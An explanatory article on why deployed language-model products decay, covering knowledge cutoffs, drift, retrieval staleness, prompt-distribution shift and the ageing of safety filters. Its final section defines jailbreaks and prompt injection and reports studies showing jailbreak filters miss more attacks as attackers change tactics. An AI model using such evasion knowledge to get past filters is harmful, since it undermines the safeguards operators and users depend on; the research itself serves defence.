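# Maintaining, retraining and monitoring deployed language-model products, and why they decay without it

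## What is a deployed language-model product, and in what sense does it decay?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It computes its replies using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its makers set by training it on a great deal of text. A language-model product is a service built around such a model for a purpose such as answering a shop's customers or explaining a city's rules to its residents. The provider is the company that trains the model and serves it to others. The operator is the organisation that builds a product on the model and offers it to users, and one company can be both.

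*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. From then on, users ask the product questions that no test included, and facts change after its training data ends. Maintenance means keeping its answers good under those conditions by monitoring quality, correcting faults, updating documents, and retraining or replacing the model.

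### The parts and who controls them

In an invented example, a tenant asks a city's housing-benefit assistant whether the rent cap applies to a particular flat. The city's software first searches a retrieval index, a store of passages from the city's guidance, for text close in meaning to the question. It appends those passages and the tenant's question to the system prompt, the standing instructions that city staff wrote, and sends everything to the provider's servers. The model runs on those servers and writes an answer, perhaps after calling a tool such as a benefit calculator. A safety filter checks the draft before the tenant sees it.

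| Part | Who controls it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider, unless the operator runs a model of its own | The provider trains a new version, swaps it in, or stops serving the old one |
| System prompt | The operator | Staff edit the wording |
| Retrieval index | The operator, though other bodies may own the source documents | Staff add, delete or re-process documents; documents left alone go out of date |
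| Tools | The operator or an outside supplier | The supplier alters the data behind the tool or the form in which it accepts requests |
| Safety filters | The operator, often alongside the provider's own | Either party tightens or loosens the rules |
| Serving software | The provider, or whoever runs the model | Engineers change hardware, request routing or numerical precision |
| Users | Nobody | New people arrive, and old ones ask about new things in new words |

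Most operators pay to use closed models, whose weights stay with the provider. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams running agents, which are products where the model carries out several steps of a task by itself. Seventeen used closed models. The others had reasons such as a volume of requests that made closed models too expensive, or regulations against sharing sensitive data. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and the Americas, so it is at best a rough guide to the industry. But cost also suggests that the practice is common. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) attribute it to the high cost of developing and maintaining a model in-house.

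Splitting a product into parts lets an operator update the retrieval sources or add a tool without retraining the model, as *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out. For example, the city can replace its page on rent caps in an afternoon.

But the parts depend on one another in ways that no file records. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of the embedding model, a smaller model that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. The index works only with the embedding model that produced its numbers. If an operator upgrades that model and forgets to rebuild the index, searches return less relevant passages and no error appears. A prompt likewise relies on assumptions about the form of the language model's output. The language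 model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, when engineers store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. When two parts no longer work together, a language-model product usually keeps returning plausible text, whereas conventional software often fails with an error message.

An operator also has less control over the model than over its own prompt or index. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that it can restore an earlier version of the prompt or index, but not a model that the provider has replaced. Ma and colleagues list dated snapshots of OpenAI's models that developers could request by name, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the point when they write that no version selector exists. However, four of the five models in that list already had a retirement date in 2024, so choosing a fixed version did little more than delay the model's replacement.

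Knowledge of the product, like control over it, is divided. The operator cannot inspect a closed model's weights or training data, and the provider may not know what the product is for unless the operator reports it. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners complained of the resulting "information asymmetry in monitoring".

### Why unchanged weights can give worse answers

People say that a model has decayed when a fixed part of the product no longer matches its surroundings, or when somebody changed a part and made the product worse. Ordinary software ages in both ways too. The weights themselves do not wear out. A file of weights copied today will hold the same numbers in ten years, and it will carry out the same computation on the same serving software.

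A formula makes the difference exact. Write x for a question, y for the right answer to it, and f for the whole product, prompt and index included, so that f(x) is the answer a user receives. Let P_t be the distribution of questions and right answers at time t: which questions come in, how often, and what would be correct for each. The expected error is then

R_t(f) = E over P_t of loss(f(x), y)

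E is the average over everything users ask at that time, and the loss is a penalty for each answer. In the simplest case the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R_t is the share of wrong answers and 1 − R_t is the accuracy. Free text seldom has a single correct wording, so in practice y is a standard that an answer has to meet. A model's replies to the same question also vary, and the average includes that variation.

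The subscript t sits on R and on P, and f has none. Error can therefore rise while the product stays exactly as it was. The distribution itself splits in two:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y given x)

P_t(x) describes what people ask, and P_t(y given x) describes which answers are right. Drift is a change in either over time. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. If the news site hires a new editor, the articles read differently but the same ones remain relevant, so the change is in the inputs. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday houses become relevant and articles about flats stop being relevant, so the right answers have changed even if the articles haven't.

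Drift also differs in pace. Gama and colleagues distinguish a sudden switch, a gradual change through many small steps, a period in which old and new patterns alternate, and the return of an earlier pattern. A single odd day is none of these and needs no repair. A new housing rule that takes effect on a set date causes sudden drift, whereas questions about heating costs that come back every winter would be recurring drift.

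One half of the formula is easier to monitor than the other. An operator can detect a change in the inputs from the questions alone, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, but detecting a change in the right answers typically takes labelled data, meaning questions that somebody has matched with the currently correct answers. Deployed products generate many questions but hardly any labels.

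A model or document is stale when its content was once right but no longer is, because the right answers changed and nobody updated it. A regression is a loss of quality that results from a change to the product, such as a new model, an edited prompt or a different server setting. In this case, f itself has changed. Ma and colleagues treat a model and its prompt as one unit when considering regressions, because they found that the same model update can help one prompt and hurt another. Neglect means leaving a deployed product without monitoring, correction or refresh. It lets errors from drift and earlier changes persist and add up, though it doesn't create new ones.

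### The housing-benefit assistant, with numbers

Suppose the invented assistant answers 92% of questions correctly on every topic at launch, and one question in ten is about rent caps. The city then changes its rent-cap rule, but nobody updates the guidance in the index, so every answer on rent caps is now wrong. Accuracy on other topics stays at 92%, so overall accuracy falls to 0.90 × 92% + 0.10 × 0%, or 82.8%. Some weeks later, rent-cap questions have grown to a quarter of all traffic, which lowers overall accuracy to 0.75 × 92%, or 69%. Both drops happened without any change to the model, prompt or index.

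| Situation | Rent-cap share of questions | Accuracy on rent caps | Accuracy on other topics | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| The rule changes | 10% | 0% | 92% | 82.8% |
| The rule changes and traffic shifts | 25% | 0% | 92% | 69% |
| Traffic shifts but the rule does not change | 25% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The last row matters for diagnosis. More questions about rent caps would not have lowered accuracy on their own, because the assistant was equally good at every topic. The shift in traffic lowered accuracy by a further 13.8 percentage points only because the rule change had already made answers on that topic worse. Gama and colleagues hold that only changes that affect the prediction decision require adaptation, and here that means adapting to the rule change. But the number of tenants misled depends on how many ask about rent caps. In a real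 city, both changes would probably happen together, since a new rule prompts people to ask about it.

The assistant's question log would not show that its answers were wrong. An analyst who saw rent caps rise from 10% to 25% of questions might well conclude that the product was popular. To find the errors, somebody has to compare a sample of answers with the rule now in force. Fixing them may then take little work. Correcting a page in the index restores the 92% accuracy, provided that the model follows the retrieved text and not what it absorbed in training.

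Decay in this sense is a decline in performance between two dates. An assistant that scored 69% on its first day and still scores 69% is a bad product, but it has not decayed, and refreshing its documents may not help. Many complaints about deployed assistants come without a launch-day measurement, so it is impossible to tell whether the assistant has decayed or was just as bad at launch.

### From models that firms trained to models that they rent

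Engineers described the upkeep problem well before today's language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) reported from experience at Google that machine-learning systems commonly incur massive maintenance costs. Building and launching such a system is fairly quick and cheap, according to the paper, but maintaining it is not. The paper applied the idea of technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the later cost of moving quickly now.

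Part of Sculley and colleagues' explanation is entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines all its input signals, so a shift in one can alter the influence of the rest. Machine-learning code may also make up 5% or less of a mature system, and the remainder, mostly code that moves data in and out, needs maintenance too. The outside world, meanwhile, is "rarely stable". For example, engineers may manually set the score above which a filter treats an email as spam. If the model later updates on new data, that threshold may no longer be valid. Tests before launch cannot catch this, so Sculley and colleagues recommend live monitoring with automated responses. Their paper reports practitioners' judgement and does not measure a rate of decay, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric.

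Those engineers trained their own models, as did most firms with a chatbot, on a small scale. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the older design, in which a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents. "I need a taxi to the station" becomes the intent to book a taxi, with the station as destination, and hand-written rules determine what happens next. The list was the design's main weakness. A bank might have separate intents for blocking a card and for replacing one, but a customer who writes "I lost my wallet" could mean either. Developers added intents until there were several hundred, and each addition could make the classifier missort messages that it had previously sorted correctly. Bocklisch and colleagues work for Rasa, which has a newer design to promote, but which also built chatbot software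 of the older kind and has first-hand experience of its faults.

Large language models infer what a user wants from the conversation, without a predefined list of intents, and need little task-specific training data (*Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, 2025). Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) reported in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components rather than from a model alone.

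When the intents went away, the upkeep moved elsewhere, some of it outside the operator's control. Sculley and colleagues' standard remedy for an input that keeps changing was to use a frozen copy until somebody had vetted the new version, which meant accepting some staleness. An operator that rents a closed model has no copy to freeze. It controls largely text, which accumulates its own debt. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, uses "prompt debt" for the build-up of instructions without owners or tests, including phrases whose purpose no one remembers and wording that suits only one model version. Dingler also offers an economic reason why it accumulates. Rerunning tests for ordinary code costs next to nothing, but every test run of a prompt means paying for model calls, so teams see the bill for testing and not the failures it would have prevented. This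 is more an argument than a finding, though a plausible one. Dingler cites Aljohani and Do, who searched more than 93,000 files for shortcuts that developers had admitted in writing and found prompts to be the largest category specific to language models, though such a count omits debt that nobody noticed.

The error of a deployed product can thus grow for several reasons. Facts change after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date beyond which its training data holds little or nothing. Users ask new questions, and attackers look for new ways to make the product misbehave. The provider changes or retires the model. Operators and providers also make updates and repairs to keep the product current, and these can break answers that were right before.

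## How quickly does a model's knowledge go out of date?

Models make two kinds of error about the world after their knowledge cutoff, and *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models* (Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell, 2024) tests them separately. The first kind involves new things, such as Hurricane Grace, which entered the Caribbean in August 2021 and so is missing from a model trained on text up to 2020. The second involves facts that have changed, such as Joe Biden going from president-elect in 2020 to president in 2021. Users will find the second kind harder to notice because the old answer was once right and reads as well as the new one.

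### How researchers measure staleness

The basic experiment is to train a model on text up to some date and test it on later text. A poor score could just mean that the later text is harder, so careful researchers also train a second model on the same amount of text, including some from the later period, and test both models on the same documents. The difference in their scores shows how much worse the first model does because it is out of date.

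Much of this work scores models by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about each next word. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum over i of log p(word i, given the words before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better.

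In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind ran this experiment with a model of 287 million weights, tiny by today's standards. They trained it on text up to September 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. On their largest news collection, its perplexity was 21.33, 16% worse than the 18.38 of a control model whose training data included the later period. The gap was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts, and it was wider for documents written longer after the training data ended.

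Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It was about 110 on words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", which was five times the overall figure. But perplexity on these words fell from 695 at their first occurrence in a document to 76 at their second, when the first was still in the model's context. The model could copy a word it had never learned, which is why supplying it with current text can help.

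Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a model with 60% more weights. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it went out of date at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model, trained on recent data, performed better.

*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) studied shorter intervals by updating a model of Twitter language every three months and testing each version on tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021. It used a variant of perplexity in which the model fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides. The version from the first quarter of 2020 did 2.29% worse on the next quarter's tweets than on its own quarter's, 7.52% worse after a year and 13.68% worse on tweets from the end of 2021. Across versions, the loss was almost 10% after one year. These percentages compare scores on different sets of tweets, so some of the change could come from the tweets themselves.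 On the same late-2021 tweets, the early-2020 version scored 5.140, 15% worse than the newest version's 4.463, though the newest version had also trained on about 29 million more tweets.

### Why some tasks hardly age

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts every word, including names and figures that no one in 2017 could have foreseen. Many products do tasks that don't require predicting them. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) chose four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date. They trained models on data from one period and tested them on each later period, measuring separately whether a fixed model gets worse and whether retraining on newer data would improve it. The scores below are for RoBERTa, the newest model they used, and 100 is a perfect score.

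| Task | Data | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Retrained model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Spotting negative product reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Assigning news articles to a section | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Only the news-sorting task showed a statistically significant decline. The model improved at spotting negative reviews, perhaps because the later ones were easier. Retraining still helped on every task, so a product can fall behind what is achievable without getting worse.

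Both sets of results can hold, because only the inputs drift in Agarwal and Nenkova's tasks, whereas the right answer to a question about who governs a country can change after an election. Lazaridou and colleagues found both patterns in their own data. Their models were substantially less accurate on questions about who held which government post in 2019 when their training data ended earlier. But when the researchers supplied a news article and asked about its contents, models trained on data to the end of 2008 and to the end of 2009 scored the same on questions from 2009.

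A model's performance can decline even when the correct answers never change, as the news articles show. The broad general training that a model receives before it learns a particular job protected most tasks. When Agarwal and Nenkova removed that training, performance fell on all four tasks, and the score for finding names dropped from 21.8 to 10.1. The study is weakened by the overlap between RoBERTa's general training data and the test years, but older models without that overlap also showed no significant decline on names or reviews.

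*Test of Time* (2025) found a similar contrast in more recent models, using two kinds of question built from the same scientific papers. For papers published after the cutoff, performance mostly declined on fill-in-the-blank questions taken word for word from the papers, but not on multi-step reasoning questions that a language model had written. Whether a model looks out of date thus depends on how much the test relies on recall.

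### How far accuracy falls in current models

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of models now in use. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on the Chinese and US markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that became public that month. The models answered from memory. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly scores, with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and called the first month at the low level the boundary of the model's knowledge.

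The decline in accuracy can be abrupt or slow. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of questions about January 2025 correctly and 27.2% of those about February, where guessing would give 25%. The accuracy of its successor, Haiku 5.5, fell gradually across questions about October 2025 through June 2026. Even the higher scores are modest because the questions require details such as the day on which an index hit its low. The scores are better for locating the end of a model's knowledge than for predicting how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

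A second test measured how well models recalled the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 87% of the results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary. An older model used as a control also did worse on the later results, and subtracting its change reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's drop to 47 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 fell from 40% to 30%, but the same correction removed nearly all of that drop.

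*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable drop with US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 picked the right value for 83% of facts from the period its knowledge covered and 39% of facts from after it. Random guessing would score about 27%. Accuracy also falls on quizzes about later news, although *NeoQA* (2025) cautions that later questions may also differ in difficulty.

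Knowledge of newly published facts therefore falls over a few months and then levels off, because little is left to lose. A product's error can go on rising, since the number of outdated facts does. Suppose that a product answers from memory, that a share c of the facts it handles changes each month, and that it gets every changed fact wrong. If a is its accuracy on unchanged facts, then after n months

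accuracy = a × (1 − c)^n

If a model starts at 92% accuracy and 1% of its correct answers go out of date each month, an invented rate, its accuracy is 81.5% after one year and 72.3% after two. The real rate differs between subjects and is rarely steady, because a single law can change thousands of answers overnight. Answers also start going out of date before launch. Haiku 4.5 came out eight months after its measured knowledge boundary, and Haiku 5.5 four months after.

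### Stated and effective cutoffs

Operators usually plan around the cutoff date that the provider publishes, but measurements sometimes show that a model's knowledge ends much earlier.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
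| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |

Older open models match their stated cutoffs less well. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the scores. They list a stated cutoff of July 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its performance dropped in September 2023. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues put the end of its news knowledge in September 2023, while Qian and colleagues find that its accuracy on financial figures falls to chance after mid-2021. A model can evidently have different cutoffs for different kinds of facts. Google acknowledges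 this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose knowledge it says is limited to January 2025 in some domains.

The training text is part of the explanation. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, by measuring its perplexity on successive dated versions of the text. The version with the lowest relative perplexity best matches what the model learned. This version often did not match the stated cutoff, and the paper gives two reasons. Developers filter out duplicate documents, but their filters miss near-copies, many of which preserve outdated versions. Developers also rely on Common Crawl's periodic archives of the web, and a new archive contains many old pages. A model trained on a 2023 archive may therefore have learned from far more text describing the world of 2019 than the world of 2023.

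Training data also covers recent events thinly, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that performance declined gradually in the months before the cutoff and, in several models, sharply after it. The paper attributes the gradual decline to a likely shortage of recent news in the training data.

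Some models seem to have learned in stages. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on questions about news up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a main round of training ended in early 2023 and that selective additions followed, but this is a guess made without inside knowledge of the training. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because a model may decline to answer a question about a recent event even when its training data covered the event. Sonnet 4 refused 47% of questions from the middle period and 95% from the last.

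A model's answer about its own knowledge cutoff can be wrong. Grok-4 gave late 2023, a year before the measured date. Llama 3.3 70B kept answering that it knew financial facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

### Has web search solved the problem?

Many assistants can now search the web or an operator's own documents before they answer. The training cutoff probably matters little when that search gives the model the right passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a passage containing the answer roughly doubled the accuracy of small models on one standard set of questions, and helped the smallest most.

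Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform provides a harder test. On July 1, 2025, the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all its districts and merged most of its 10,035 wards into 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the official conversion tables to create 7,995 questions with exact old and new answers. Seven small models that had not been trained on information about the reform answered about a third of the questions correctly from memory. When given an up-to-date passage, they answered 71–98% of a subset of the questions correctly. Search can therefore correct most of these errors if the model runs a search, finds a current page and uses what it says.

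The first condition fails when nothing in the question signals that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on older, less protective US standards and didn't mention that the European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024. The model had no search tool, but they warn that a model with one may not recognise such a question as time-sensitive. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returns today's date. Five never called it when they were not instructed to and step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Under the same conditions, the sixth called it for 29% of questions and still gave the old province each time.

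Software that flags answers that are probably stale could trigger searches more reliably. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a classifier that scores 0.882 at detecting such answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is 0.840 if the model's cutoff is known only to within a year.

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 usually named the new province when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. But when the question only gave an old address and asked for its province, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question brought six models to 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt, where an operator would naturally put it, worked much less well. With reasoning off,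 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers.

Some models may have given the old province because the question named an abolished district. When the question used a ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first in most of its answers. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Adding a date to the question also led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place some wards that had not changed province in a neighbouring one.

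The third condition concerns what the search returns. The web contains both old and new pages, and Phan and Nguyen reproduced this by supplying one passage from before the reform and one from after. The seven small models gave outdated answers in 14–30% of cases, compared with 2–19% when given only the new passage. Labelling each passage with its date improved results by at most 4 percentage points. Five models whose training already covered the reform gave outdated answers in only 0–5% of cases, so more recent training seems to help a model choose between sources. However, the cause is uncertain because those five also differed from the others in size or provider.

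The date on a search result may mislead. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the date is often when a page was first published, although the text may have changed since. A filter that discards pages with old dates could remove a government page that staff have kept current for ten years.

These experiments show ways a model's answers can be out of date even with retrieval, but none tested a commercial assistant with live web search, so they don't measure how often this happens in such products. *Are LLMs Prescient?* found that accuracy still declined over time when models received retrieved news articles, though it tested forecasting, which is harder than looking up a rule.

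### Which products are most exposed

Products are most likely to give outdated answers when they rely on the model's memory for facts that change on a set date, such as benefit rules, tax rates, safety limits, office-holders and addresses. The risk is greatest when users phrase questions in old terms. For example, a tenant might ask the invented housing-benefit assistant about a scheme that has since been renamed. Small models deserve particular caution. Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, compared with 46% for the 27B version, so it tried to answer many more questions whose answers it was unlikely to know.

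A product that retrieves documents depends less on the model's cutoff and more on how well those documents are maintained. The seven small Vietnamese results suggest that deleting a superseded page matters as well as adding the new one, because a model that finds both may follow the old one.

Outdated knowledge least affects products that work on text the user supplies, because summarising a report, extracting dates from a contract or judging the tone of a review draws little on recent facts. Sorting messages by topic seems to fall in between, judging by the news articles, where accuracy slipped over more than a decade. A coding assistant probably spans the range. Its ability to explain a function on the screen should decline slowly, but calls it writes from memory to an outside library will fail once the library changes.

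## What happens when users and attackers change their behaviour?

A product receives different requests when new people start using it and when existing users change their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated these two causes by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Across all traffic, simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of requests to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed, although their sentences became 6–10% longer, about a third of the change across the whole population, and they asked for a narrower range of things over time. Most of the shift came from people who joined later and used the chatbot differently from the start.

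New users can also make requests simpler. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its assistant Claude rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of winter holidays. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19% as new sign-ups brought more casual users.

It is less clear whether people try harder tasks as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier brought more demanding work. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after allowing for the task, model and country, though Claude itself judged success. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by practice, but it compared different people at one moment and acknowledges that dissatisfied users may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over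 time and found that future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. Learning therefore seems to be the smaller part of the explanation, at least for a search chatbot in 2024.

Users also change how they phrase their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compares 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Instructions dominated in both years and became slightly more common, while purely social messages became rarer. The model can also influence what people type. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers 138,000 conversations, and the share in which a person took up at least one of the model's suggestions grew from about 11% to almost 50%. This steering became more prominent after the release of GPT-4o. A provider's new model may therefore change an operator's traffic even if the users have no new needs.

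### Testing models on other people's prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested how much such shifts matter to a model trained on a product's earlier users. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They divided the English prompts into 12 consecutive periods, then into eight groups of users by how early they joined and how often they wrote, and then into nine regions, such as Tokyo and Michigan. They paired training prompts from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings.

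Seegmiller and Preum used 27 training sets, each with 5,000 or 10,000 prompts and the replies that OpenAI's models had given. They fine-tuned three existing models on each set, that is, trained them further on its examples, which produced 81 models with 7 to 14 billion weights each. In every setting, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from that setting. For example, a model trained on prompts from California and an oracle trained on prompts from Tokyo both answered 100 new prompts from Tokyo. GPT-4o, the judge model, then picked the better answer or declared a tie.

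To measure how far the prompts had shifted, the researchers used MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 for comparing machine-written text with human text. Software converts the prompts to numbers, as it does for a retrieval index, and sorts similar ones into clusters. Let P be the share of training prompts in each cluster, and Q the share of test prompts. MAUVE compares both with blends of the two:

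R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

The distance of P from a blend is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, R_λ) = sum over clusters k of P_k × log(P_k / R_λ,k)

and the distance of Q has the same form. Plotting exp(−c × KL(Q, R_λ)) against exp(−c × KL(P, R_λ)) for every λ, where c is a fixed constant, gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. If P and Q are identical, both distances are zero and the score is 1. If the two collections share no clusters, it is close to 0. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

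| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

These are averages over the three base models, and the rows do not add up to exactly 100%. The study's headline figure is the mean loss rate of 73%, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge preferred the oracle's answer. The judge recorded which answer was better but not by how much, so the loss rate does not measure how far quality fell. A model whose answers were always slightly less complete than the oracle's could lose every comparison.

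Time alone had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54% of comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each win half. The loss rate tended to grow with the time between training and test. One model trained on the first four periods lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from the eighth.

The oracle won nearly all the comparisons between user groups and between regions. Better training data in one group cannot explain this, because every group appeared on both sides of the comparison. Surprisingly, user groups produced twice the loss rate that time periods did, even though their prompts were more alike. The design probably explains some of the difference. The oracle for the eighth period trained on a sample from all eight periods, so much of its data resembled that of the model it was compared with, whereas the oracle for a user group trained on that group alone.

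Repetition may account for more of it. Seegmiller and Preum kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but the split they describe allows one person's prompts to appear in both sets. They noticed that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. Their two sample prompts from Pennsylvania both ask for scripts about college sport and could easily come from one person. An oracle trained on someone's earlier requests has an advantage on that person's next one. Language may matter too, since one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French.

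WildChat is also an unusual source. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even its light users asked for programming help in 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% for light users of Bing Copilot. The order and length of the answers may have affected the judge's decisions, despite instructions to ignore them. Doubling the model from 7 to 14 billion weights did not reduce the losses, but that is weak evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and are trained on far more varied data than 10,000 prompts.

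The study measures how much better a model would do if it were trained on data from its current users. It does not measure decay, because it never compares one model's quality at two dates. The results are most relevant to an operator that fine-tunes a small model on its own traffic and then opens the product to a new group of customers. It makes sense for an operator that rents a frontier model to test it on the new group's questions, but there is no reason to expect an 88% loss rate.

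### How safety filters age

Some users change their requests to make a model do something its rules forbid, and a prompt written for this purpose is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Many operators use a safety filter against both, usually a small model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The filter can catch a smaller share of attacks over time even if its code and weights stay the same.

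Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how well a jailbreak filter works as attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests arranged by date from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they set the filter to block no more than 0.1% of harmless requests, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining it every week cut that to 0.3%.

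They kept false alarms that low because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. A product that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 10,000 at 1%.

The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. The filter classified each week's requests, and Piet and colleagues then trained the next version as if those classifications were correct. This worked only when the first version was good enough, as the share of missed jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3% shows:

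| Human-labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on human labels | Retrained weekly on the filter's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

With only a week of labelled data and monthly retraining, training the filter on its own labels barely helped, and it still missed 4.4%. Errors in one round become training data for the next, so an operator that wants to label less data overall should probably label more at the start.

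The direction of the result in this experiment is more dependable than the monthly rate, because the dates are partly reconstructed. Most of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 prompts from a public website, and Piet and colleagues used users' votes to estimate how popular each prompt was on a given day. The prompts are also from 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand.

### Filters that were weaker than their test scores

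A filter can seem to decline after release because the tests before release were too easy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained filters on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. In the usual test, which holds back some prompts from each collection, one filter had a 0.996 chance of rating a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When Fomin held back a whole collection at a time, that chance fell to 0.912. Across four underlying models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The filters had partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from, which helps when a collection is entirely malicious or entirely harmless.

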